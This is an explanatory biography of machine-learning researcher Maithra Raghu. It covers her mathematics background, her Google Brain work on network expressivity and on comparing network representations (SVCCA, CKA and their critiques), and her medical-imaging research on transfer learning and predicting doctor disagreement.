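# Maithra Raghu: from mathematics and Google Brain to Samaya AI

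## Mathematics, Cornell and the first work at Google Brain (to 2017)

Maithra Raghu is a machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Samaya AI, which builds AI agents for financial firms. From 2015 to 2022 she worked at Google Brain, an AI research group within Google, where she studied what neural networks learn from data. Researchers read her work mainly for its methods of comparing neural networks, beginning with SVCCA in 2017, and for its studies of AI in medicine. She is also on the TIME100 AI list for 2025, according to the Masters of Scale podcast page for *What finance gets wrong about AI*.

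### From school competitions to Cornell

On her website, Raghu traces her interest in mathematics and computer science to her school years, when she competed in national olympiads and represented the UK. The international competition on record is the China Girls' Mathematical Olympiad of August 2010, which the UK entered that year for the first time. In *Chinese Girls’ Mathematical Olympiad 2010*, the team's leader, Ceri Fiddes, lists Raghu, then at the Henrietta Barnett School, as one of four members and reports that the team placed 28th of 48. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *China Girls Mathematical Olympiad results* (2010), she scored 33 points out of 120, exactly the threshold for a bronze medal, with 30 of them from full marks on two of the eight problems. A profile in the health-news outlet STAT, *A Google Brain scientist turns to AI to make medicine more personal*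 (2020), mentions "international Math Olympiad competitions", which could easily be read as the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the UK IMO Register, a database of past UK teams, lists other people for that competition in those years.

She then studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, where she earned bachelor's and master's degrees, according to Metacast's *Learning the internals of Machine Learning systems and tips for PhD* (2021). In 2014 she began a PhD in computer science at Cornell under Jon Kleinberg, a theorist known for his work on networks and algorithms.

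She started at Google a year later and finished her doctorate in 2020, so she held both positions for about five years. Biographies from the period therefore describe her differently. MIT Rising Stars' *Maithra Raghu*, from 2018, describes her as a PhD student who collaborates with Google Brain, while O'Reilly's *Maithra Raghu*, for a 2019 conference, lists her as both a PhD candidate and a Google research scientist. Her doctoral research and her Google research are not clearly separate. Kleinberg co-authored much of this work, and the early papers on neural networks list both affiliations.

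### Choosing a team by individual scores

In the earliest paper on her publication list, *Team Performance with Test Scores* (2015), Kleinberg and Raghu asked whether an employer who can test applicants only individually can still assemble a good team. Lu Hong and Scott Page had argued that choosing the top scorers works poorly because people who do well on the same test may be too similar.

Kleinberg and Raghu modeled each candidate as a random variable, a set of possible performance levels with a probability for each. Team members attempt the task independently and only the best attempt counts, as in a design contest, so the value of a team of k people is the expected maximum of their results. Kleinberg and Raghu proved that the obvious test, ranking candidates by average performance, can produce a team worse than the best one by a factor of k. They proposed scoring each candidate's "potential"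 instead, which is the expected best result of k independent tries by that candidate.

To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose a firm wants a team of ten, and the team is worth as much as its best member's work. Steady candidates always produce work worth 1.1. Risky candidates produce work worth 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, so they average 1. Ranking by average selects ten steady people, and the team is worth 1.1. A team of ten risky people would have an expected value of 100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 9.6. The potential score selects the risky candidates because the expected best of ten tries is also 9.6 for one risky candidate, but only 1.1 for a steady one.

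The main theorem is that a team chosen by potential always comes within a constant factor of the best possible team, and that this factor is below 30 for teams of any size. The guarantee is weak for small teams, since ranking candidates by their plain averages already guarantees a factor of ten for a team of ten. With the new score, however, the guaranteed factor does not keep growing as teams get larger. The tester also has to know each candidate's chances of a rare success, and one interview will not show how likely a one-in-a-hundred event is.

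No score based on each candidate alone can always identify the best team. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghu, one candidate always delivers 1, and another delivers 4/3 half the time and otherwise nothing. The steady candidate is the better partner for a colleague who delivers 2 half the time (the pair is worth 3/2, against 4/3 with the risky candidate), but the risky one is the better partner for a second steady colleague (7/6 against 1). Because a score must rank the two candidates the same way whoever the colleague is, Kleinberg and Raghu concluded that no score can guarantee a result closer than a factor of 9/8 to the optimum.

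The positive result also depends on the contest rule. If a team's value is the number of distinct perspectives its members bring, the case Hong and Page had in mind, selecting people by individual scores cannot guarantee a team within any constant factor of the best, because those scores don't reflect how much members' perspectives overlap. *Submodular Maximization using Test Scores* (2016) extends the approach to a planner who must both select people and assign them to several projects.

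### Networks, weights and representations

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The most common rule, the ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a unit with a bias of zero receives 0.5 and 2 through weights of 4 and −0.5, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the unit passes on 1. If the second weight were −2, the sum would be −2, and the unit would pass on 0. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each layer.

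The weights start out random. During training, the network processes many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Nobody specifies what an individual unit should respond to, so researchers need tools to find out what a trained network has learned.

When an image enters the network, each unit in a layer produces a number, and together these numbers are the layer's representation of the image. In a layer of 100 units, the representation is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a space of 100 dimensions. The distance between the points for two images shows how differently the layer represents them.

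### Depth and the length of a curve

Raghu's first two papers on neural networks date from June 2016. She wrote them with Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Google Brain and with Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. They are the earliest papers with Sohl-Dickstein on her publication list. How the collaboration began is undocumented, but she and Sohl-Dickstein both worked at Google Brain by then.

The subject was expressivity, the range of functions that a network of a given depth and width can compute. Theorists had already shown that some deep networks with hand-picked weights compute functions that shallow networks of similar size cannot. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017, instead examined typical networks, using random weights to represent the typical case.

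Their method starts with a curve through the space of inputs, for example a circular arc that leads from one image to another. They feed every point of the curve through the network, and the points' representations in each layer form a new curve. Its length is the sum of the distances between neighbouring points, or in calculus notation ∫‖dx/dt‖dt. A network that greatly bends and stretches its inputs will turn a short arc into a long, tangled curve.

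Depth matters so much because each layer multiplies the small distance between two neighbouring points on the curve by a roughly constant factor. If a layer has k units and random weights with variance σ²/k, where σ sets the overall scale, multiplying by the weights changes this distance by a factor of about σ. The width has little effect because dividing the variance by k offsets the number of units. The ReLU rule then sets about half the units to zero, which halves the squared distance. After d layers, the distance has grown by the combined factor to the d-th power, and adding up the distances between all neighbouring points gives the same growth for the whole curve.

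The proof has to deal with one complication. Which units fall silent depends on the input itself, so the weights and the silencing are not independent. Raghu and colleagues got round this by tracking only the part of each step at right angles to the current point, and the theorem accordingly covers curves that have such a part. They state it up to a constant, whose value, one half, comes out of the proof in their appendix. For a ReLU network without biases, and leaving out a correction that is negligible at ordinary widths and a constant close to 1 for circular arcs, the bound is:

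expected length in layer d ≥ [ (σ/2) × √(k/(k+1)) ]ᵈ × length of the original curve

With σ = 3 and a width of 100, each layer contributes a factor of at least 1.49, and ten layers make the curve at least 55 times as long. Other settings show what depth, width and weight scale each do:

| Weight scale σ | Width k | Layers d | Guaranteed length, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 55 times |
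| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 57 times |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | about 3,000 times |
| √2 | 100 | 10 | 0.03 times |

Making the network ten times wider leaves the growth factor almost unchanged, while doubling its depth squares the factor. The last row shows a weight scale of σ² = 2, a common choice in practice because the stretching and the silencing roughly cancel. At that scale the bound does not guarantee any growth, which agrees with measurements of an image-recognition network that Raghu and colleagues initialized at σ² = 2. Before training, that network was not in the regime of exponential growth.

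They were interested in length as a proxy for complexity. A ReLU network computes a linear function for each pattern of active and inactive units, so more patterns allow a more complex function. They proved that with m inputs and n hidden layers of width k, the number of patterns is at most of the order of k to the power mn, whatever the weights, so depth is again in the exponent and width in the base. In experiments with "hard tanh" units, whose output stays between −1 and 1, the number of switches between patterns along a curve rose in proportion to its length. The short *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) presents this proportionality as the link between the various measures.

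For ReLU networks, length is a less reliable stand-in because it can grow through magnification alone. Tripling every weight in a ten-layer network without biases multiplies all its outputs, and the length of every curve, by 3¹⁰, but doesn't move the patches. Hard tanh networks don't have this problem because their outputs are bounded, so a very long curve has to fold. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* gives a separate bound for them, also exponential in depth. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) later connected the ReLU bound to the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. This is perhaps the more natural way to read the bound.

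In the companion paper, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) measured curvature as well as length, because even a straight line can be long. Their theory, for very wide random networks, depends on a single stretch factor, which is determined by the scales of the weights and biases. If the factor is below 1, neighbouring inputs merge as they pass through the layers. If it is above 1, they drift apart as in a chaotic system. This chaos is "transient" because it lasts only for as many layers as the network has. In the chaotic phase, total curvature grows exponentially with depth but not with width, and simulations with 1,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions. Researchers who study random networks still cite the paper, for instance in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural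 Networks* (2025).

### What happened in trained networks

Raghu and colleagues then turned to trained networks. If a disturbance grows with every layer it passes through, a disturbance near the input should do the most damage. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 reduced accuracy by 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when added to the first layer, but by barely 0.02 when added to the fifth. The experiment fits the theory but does not isolate the cause, because equal noise is not an equal proportional disturbance when layers differ in size and in the scale of their weights.

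In a second test, on the MNIST handwritten digits, they trained a single layer and left the others at their random initial values. The network performed better the closer the trained layer was to the input. They kept the number of trainable weights the same each time, so a difference in that number can't explain the result.

Training also lengthened the curves. The network that had started outside the growth regime moved into it because its weights grew as it learned. Batch normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer, made the curves shorter and the representations more stable. Raghu and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by penalizing length directly. Their "trajectory regularization" matched batch normalization in accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it made training slightly slower. They recommended it as simpler because it works the same way in training and in use.

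These last results are hard to reconcile with the idea that longer curves mean a better network. A classifier has to treat two photographs of the same dog alike, which is harder if the network maps nearly identical inputs to points far apart. The theorem concerns the functions available to a network with random weights. It does not establish that training will find a useful one, or that a function that fits the training examples will work on new ones, and the evidence from trained networks comes from a few models on two small image datasets. Curve length also does not show which features of an image a layer detects, or whether two separately trained networks detect the same ones.

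## Comparing what networks learn (2017–2022)

Between 2017 and 2022, Raghu and her co-authors developed ways to compare whole layers of neural networks and used them to study how networks learn. Comparing layers unit by unit can make them look different even when they carry the same information. If engineers train the same network twice on the same photographs, starting from different random weights, the trained networks may be equally accurate, yet unit 7 of one has no particular relation to unit 7 of the other. A network can also spread one feature over many units.

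### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared layers through their responses to a common set of images. Raghu wrote the paper with Sohl-Dickstein, Justin Gilmer of Google Brain and Jason Yosinski of Uber AI Labs. The method has four steps:

1. Feed the same images through both networks and record how strongly each unit responds to each image. With m images, every unit yields a list of m numbers.
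2. Within each layer, use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find the combinations of units (directions) along which the responses vary most. Keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variation and discard the rest, which is mostly noise.
3. Apply CCA. It finds the weighted combination of directions in one layer and the weighted combination in the other that correlate most strongly. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, until the smaller layer has no directions left.
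4. Average the correlations.

In matrix notation, CCA chooses the weights a and b to maximize

ρ = aᵀΣ_XY b / ( √(aᵀΣ_XX a) × √(bᵀΣ_YY b) )

where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariances within each layer and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. If this produces k pairs, the score is

SVCCA similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

For a small example, take two networks, A and B, with two units each and four images:

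| Image | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Each unit of A has a correlation of at most 0.71 with any unit of B. But half the sum of B's units equals A's unit 1, and half their difference equals unit 2. CCA finds both combinations, so both correlations are 1, and the similarity is also 1. It makes sense to ignore this mixing because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums and can undo it.

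The layers needed far fewer directions than they had units. In a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Raghu and her co-authors restricted a layer of 512 units to its top 25 SVCCA directions, and accuracy barely fell. When they instead kept only the most active units, or random ones, they needed many more to reach the same accuracy.

They also compared each layer at successive points in training with the layers of the finished network. They did this for a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and for a residual network (ResNet), which adds "skip connections" that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. In both, layers closer to the input settled into their final form earlier, except for the very top layers.

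This suggested that training could take less computation if the lower layers were no longer updated once they had finished learning. "Freeze Training" stops updating the layers one after another from the bottom, so in a ten-layer network the third layer would freeze three tenths of the way through training. It avoids computing updates for the frozen layers and, averaged over ten runs, also improved accuracy on new images. The test covered only two networks on CIFAR-10, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

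Convolutional layers can have so many units that their covariance matrices become too large to handle. Raghu and her co-authors proved that a Fourier transform splits the covariance matrix into small blocks, which a computer can process one at a time. The result is exact if the dataset includes every shifted copy of its images. They used this method to compare the layers of a large ResNet with its outputs for particular classes. The network became sensitive to fire trucks in earlier layers than to dog breeds, and its sensitivity to similar-looking breeds changed in almost the same way across layers.

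### Weighting the correlations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found evidence against treating every direction as equally important, as a plain average does. Ari Morcos was then at DeepMind, and Samy Bengio, of Google Brain, is one of the mentors Raghu names on her website. The three researchers observed that many of the correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had stabilized early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable ones soon no longer resembled their earlier versions. They concluded that the unstable directions were noise that the network did not need.

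Their refinement, projection-weighted CCA, gives each correlation a weight:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

similarity = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₖρₖ

Here zⱼ is the list of responses of unit j, and hᵢ is the i-th CCA direction, scaled to length 1. A direction that accounts for much of the units' responses gets a large weight.

Suppose a third network, C, responds to the four images with 1.2, 0.8, −1.2 and −0.8 in one unit and with 0.8, 1.2, −0.8 and −1.2 in the other. The units are almost copies of each other. Half their sum matches A's unit 1 perfectly, while the difference between them correlates with nothing in A. That difference makes up about 4% of C's variation, so the 99% cut doesn't remove it, and SVCCA averages correlations of 1 and 0 to get 0.5. Projection weighting based on C's units gives the shared direction five sixths of the weight, for a similarity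 of 0.83. If the weights are based on A's units instead, the two directions count equally and the similarity is again 0.5.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio used the new measure to compare networks that generalize with networks that memorize. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them. The early layers were about equally similar within both groups. In later layers, the generalizing networks were much more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. The memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to the generalizing networks, which suggests that networks can memorize the same arbitrary labels in different ways.

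Wider networks also resembled each other more than narrower ones did. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity might predict accuracy without a separate set of test images.

This has not held up as a general rule. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. For a simple linear network, they derived a formula for the correlation between the two representations. When signal and noise are equally strong, the formula gives a correlation of 0.17 with half as many examples as input dimensions, 0 with equal numbers, and 0.5 with twice as many examples. More data can therefore make networks less alike before it makes them more alike. In both linear and nonlinear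 networks, greater similarity did not always go with better performance on new data. Umar and Laio varied noise and sample size rather than width, and used a measure based on nearest neighbours, so the 2018 correlation may still hold for the networks Morcos and colleagues studied.

### The criticism of CCA, and CKA

The most serious criticism came from within Google Brain. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues objected that CCA's score does not change under any invertible linear map (any reversible mixing and rescaling of the units), the property that had made it attractive. They proved that any measure with this property gives the same result for all layers with at least as many units as there are data points, provided the units' responses are sufficiently independent.

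This happens because each unit's responses to n images form a list of n numbers. Weighted combinations of n independent lists can produce every possible list of n numbers, so CCA will find a perfect match for any responses in the other network, even if that network has random weights. In the four-image example, three independent units would be enough, since CCA first subtracts each unit's average. Convolutional layers often have more units than the dataset has images.

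Kornblith and colleagues also argued that CCA discards useful information. Separately trained networks tend to share their directions of largest variation, but CCA weights these no more heavily than the directions of smallest variation. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA were both meant to correct for this, and the theorem does not fully apply to them. SVCCA is invariant to a linear map only if the map leaves the retained directions the same, and projection-weighted CCA lacks this invariance altogether, so the case against these two methods rests mainly on experiments.

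Their alternative, CKA, compares images before it compares networks. For each network, it builds a table of how similar every pair of images is, measured by the dot product of their representations after subtracting each unit's average. It then compares the two tables, K and L, entry by entry:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change the score, but stretching it more in one direction than another does. Networks A and B score 1 because B's table is double A's, while A and C score 0.71.

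For the test, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
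| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Changing SVCCA's 99% cut-off did not help. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, have layers that are all the same width. The gap was much smaller for them, and all the measures passed.

The test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) note in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, that such tests depend on assumptions like this because similarity has no general ground truth. The assumption is reasonable for copies of one network, so a method that does no better than chance on the test is hard to defend.

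Raghu had commented on the manuscript and soon switched to CKA herself, after also using CCA on medical-imaging networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), which she wrote with Vinay Ramasesh and Ethan Dyer, describes SVCCA as one of the first algorithms of its type but uses CKA for its measurements.

### Wide and deep networks

Raghu and Kornblith then worked with Thao Nguyen, a resident researcher at Google, on *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). Large networks produce too much data to hold in memory at once, so the three researchers first adapted CKA to process images in batches of 256. They then trained ResNets of many sizes and plotted the similarity between every pair of layers as a heatmap.

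In large networks, a bright square on the heatmap marked a long run of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith called this the "block structure" and found that it depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When they reduced the amount of data, narrower networks developed it too.

Inside the block, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for most of the variation, and each layer passed it to the next. Removing this component from the data almost erased the block. Some of the layers also appeared redundant, since deleting them from the middle of the network had little effect on accuracy. Networks of different shapes had similar representations outside the block, but even copies of the same network had different representations inside it.

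Wide and deep networks with the same overall accuracy also made somewhat different mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the wide networks were slightly more accurate on structures and landscapes (74.9% against 74.6%), and the deep ones on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). These differences were statistically significant with 100 networks per design, but too small to guide the choice of a network.

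It was still unclear why every large network had a block but no two had the same one. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the cause to a small number of images that produced very strong responses. These "dominant datapoints" had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in a copy trained from different starting weights. A plain blue image produced even stronger responses in the first network than the photographs did.

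When they left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, removing 1% was enough. Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the block.

In the 2020 heatmaps, a score near 1 between two layers in the block therefore mostly reflects how they respond to a few unusual images, and the layers may respond quite differently to the rest. The strong responses are real, and the block also appeared, less sharply, with other versions of CKA.

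### Vision transformers

By 2021, transformers could classify images as well as convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses "attention" to set how much each patch draws on every other patch, near or far, while a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) asked whether the two types of network learn the same solution. Kornblith was again a co-author, joined by Alexey Dosovitskiy, who had led the work that introduced the vision transformer.

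The heatmaps showed distinct lower and upper stages in ResNets, while transformer layers resembled each other from bottom to top. Representations in the lower half of a ResNet's layers were similar to those in about the lowest quarter of a transformer's, so the transformer needed fewer layers to reach them.

Attention explained part of the difference. Even in the lowest layers, some of the transformer's attention units ("heads") drew information from nearby patches, while others drew it from across the whole image. The local heads produced representations close to those of a ResNet's lower layers, and the resemblance fell steadily as Raghu and her co-authors included more far-reaching heads. The transformer had to learn the local heads from data. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet, rather than on a private Google collection of 300 million images, did not develop them in their lower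 layers and performed much worse.

Skip connections explained the similarity between layers. When Raghu and her co-authors trained transformers without skip connections in one block of layers, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it. Accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. These results describe the image classifiers of 2021, and even then they depended heavily on the training data.

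### How reliable the scores are

CKA became the standard measure, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that both CKA and SVCCA can report similarity where there is none. If one shuffles the images for one network, so that its responses no longer correspond to the other's, the score should drop to zero. Instead it stays above zero, by an amount that grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of images. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers further inflates the scores of deep networks, because they have more pairs and so more chances of a high score.

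Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. They applied the correction to a well-known claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the trend in SVCCA disappeared. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether models agree on which items are nearest neighbours.

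This problem affects Raghu's later work less than one might expect. Her papers with Kornblith on block structure and vision transformers used a version of CKA that corrects for the number of images, and Gröger and colleagues found that their method closely matches such corrections. The heatmaps also show all pairs of layers, not just the best-matching ones. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA had no such correction, but when Morcos and colleagues compared narrow and wide networks in 2018, they used 128 randomly chosen filters from each network, which kept the size constant.

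Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that even the corrected version of CKA underestimates similarity when researchers can record only some of the units. By their formula, two identical representations with 300 equally important dimensions would score only about 0.4 if researchers sampled 200 units from each. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but much less so for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit in a layer.

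A low score also does not prove that two networks work differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero because they duplicate different units. Suppose one version of network A has ten copies of unit 1 and another has ten copies of unit 2. If the next layer gives each copy a tenth of the original weight, the outputs are unchanged, but the CKA between the two versions falls from 1 to 0.20. With a hundred copies, it falls to 0.02. Plain CCA would still return 1 because it is insensitive to linear maps, the property Kornblith and colleagues had criticized.

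Neither measure is right for every purpose, so findings that rest on more than one kind of evidence are the safest. One such finding is the order in which layers settle. Morcos and colleagues saw it again in recurrent networks, which process text word by word, and it showed up with CCA and, less clearly, with two simpler distance measures. The attention distances and the networks with missing skip connections support the vision-transformer results. The block structure is also well established, but it reflects a strong response to a few images and is not evidence that whole stretches of a network do the same thing. As a way of matching layers in convolutional networks, SVCCA did little better than chance and is now mainly of historical interest.

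## Medical images, doctors' second opinions and the thesis (2018–2020)

From 2018, Raghu used her methods for comparing neural network layers in research on medical images, and studied how doctors and networks could share diagnostic work. She told STAT that her interest in medicine came partly from a skiing injury. An X-ray and an MRI scan didn't settle the diagnosis, and she waited days for a doctor to confirm that she had torn a knee ligament. In the meantime, a family friend who was a doctor gave her an informal reading. When she arrived at Cornell in 2014 and saw networks learning to recognize cats and fire trucks, she thought a network might have read her scan early, with a radiologist confirming the result later. With even a warning of a possible tear, she would have known to avoid walking.

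She did not expect such systems to replace doctors. "Medicine is fundamentally human," she said in the same interview. She hoped networks would help with the overload of patient data so that doctors had more time for people.

### Pretraining on everyday photographs

Medical datasets are usually much smaller than ImageNet, which has roughly one million photographs. Engineers therefore relied on transfer learning. They took a large network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs (pretraining) and trained it further on medical images. This does not obviously help, because a photograph usually has one clear subject, such as a dog, while the signs of disease in an image of the retina may be a few tiny red dots.

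*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested the practice on two large datasets. Raghu shared first authorship with Chiyuan Zhang of Google Brain, and Bengio was the fourth author. One dataset had about 250,000 training photographs of the retina, graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the eye's blood vessels. Patients graded 3 or higher need to see a specialist at once. The other dataset had 223,000 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions.

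They compared two standard networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, with four simpler convolutional networks of their own, which they called CBR. Each network started either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The score is the AUC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for the retina, with the full data and with only 5,000 training images:

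| Network | Weights (millions) | Full data, random start | Full data, pretrained | 5,000 images, random start | 5,000 images, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 | 96.6% | 96.7% | – | – |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.7% | 95.8% | – | – |
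| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8% | 95.8% | – | – |

With the full dataset, pretraining added at most 0.3 points. The smallest network had a twentieth of the weights of the best one and scored within a point of it, although it was far worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. Performance on ImageNet therefore did not reliably predict performance on retinal images.

With 5,000 images, pretraining improved ResNet-50's score by 2.4 points but barely helped the smaller networks. ResNet-50's gain shrank to 0.4 points with 50,000 images and 0.1 with 100,000. Raghu and her co-authors concluded that pretraining helped mainly because ResNet-50 is too large for so little data. That is a reasonable reading, but a hospital with 5,000 images would still have got its best score from the large pretrained network.

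The results for chest X-rays were more mixed. Pretraining raised the score for edema, or fluid in the lungs, in all five networks tested, including from 84.9% to 89.8% in CBR-Tiny. It lowered the score for consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, in four of the five. The paper describes pretraining as slightly harmful for detecting an enlarged heart, but in its table four of the five networks did better with pretraining. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, though the biggest gains for edema are. "Little benefit" is therefore too strong a summary of the X-ray results, although it is fair for the retinal ones.

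A later paper, *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024), also reports that transfer learning does not consistently help with medical images, and that features learned from ImageNet suit grey-scale scans worst. The *Transfusion* results do not fit the second finding well, because colour photographs of the retina gained almost nothing from pretraining while some of the grey X-ray tasks gained several points. The results also do not settle whether a network should be pretrained on medical images instead, because all the pretraining in *Transfusion* used ImageNet.

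### Where the benefit came from

Pretrained networks learned faster, even where their final scores were no better. This might have been because their features were useful for medical images, or because the scale of their weights made training easier. That scale affects how signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers, as in Raghu's 2016 work on random networks.

To separate the two explanations, Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. This kept the scale of the weights but destroyed every learned feature. Training still sped up considerably. With 10,000 retinal images, the random weights raised ResNet-50's score from 93.3% to 94.4%, compared with 94.8% for the real pretrained weights. About three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on features learned from photographs.

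Raghu and her co-authors then used CCA to compare each layer before and after medical training, to find which features the networks did reuse. Pretrained layers stayed closer to their starting point than randomly initialized ones only near the bottom of the network. The lowest layer of ResNet-50 changed little even when it started from random weights, so a high similarity score alone did not prove reuse. To reduce the risk of automatic perfect matches in CCA, they treated each image position as a separate data point and sampled a limited number of units.

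An experiment that did not depend on CCA gave better evidence. They copied pretrained weights into only the lowest layers, started the rest at random, and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first layer gave the largest single gain in speed. A ResNet-50 with pretrained weights up to its second block and half the usual width above that matched full transfer in both speed and score. Even artificial first-layer filters, striped patterns that respond to edges at particular angles, worked as well as the pretrained ones.

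A similar question arose about model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a popular method for learning new tasks from a few examples. MAML trains on many small tasks to find starting weights that need only a few adjustment steps for each new task. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues blocked those adjustments in every layer except the last. Accuracy on new image tasks fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Feature reuse therefore explains most of MAML's success on these tasks, though the training tasks and the new ones came from the same image collection. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), a rival method called BOIL does better when the new tasks come from a different dataset, so reuse may not be the best strategy there.

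### Predicting when doctors will disagree

A network trained on doctors' grades also learns from their disagreements. For more than 20% of the images in the retinal data, doctors disagreed about whether the patient should be referred to a specialist. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) set out to predict this disagreement, because it identifies patients who might need a second opinion. Katy Blumer of Google Brain was joint first author, and the group included the physician Ziad Obermeyer and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan.

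One of their measures is the chance that two grades, drawn at random from those an image received, will differ:

disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

Here p₁ is the share of doctors who gave grade 1, and so on. If two doctors give grade 1 and a third gives grade 3, the disagreement is 1 − 4/9 − 1/9 = 4/9.

The usual way to predict how much doctors will disagree about an image is to train a network to diagnose it, then calculate how widely the network's predicted probabilities are spread over the five grades. Raghu and her co-authors instead trained a network to predict high or low disagreement directly. They proved that the usual method overestimates disagreement on average if doctors know things about the patient that the image doesn't show.

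Suppose two patients have identical images but different medical histories. All the doctors give the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3, so they don't disagree about either patient. A diagnostic network receives only the image, so it learns to give each grade a probability of one half, and the formula turns this into a disagreement of 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The direct network learns the average of the two true disagreement values, which is 0. The general proof relies on the disagreement formula being concave, which means that averaging the grade probabilities and then applying the formula never gives a lower number than applying the formula first and then averaging.

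Hidden information may not explain why direct prediction did better on retinal images, however. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that the doctors graded these images by looking at the photograph. Direct prediction also did better in an artificial test in which nothing was hidden and labels became less reliable as photographs became blurrier. On CIFAR-10 images, its AUC for spotting conflicting labels was 85.3%, compared with 79.1% for the classifier.

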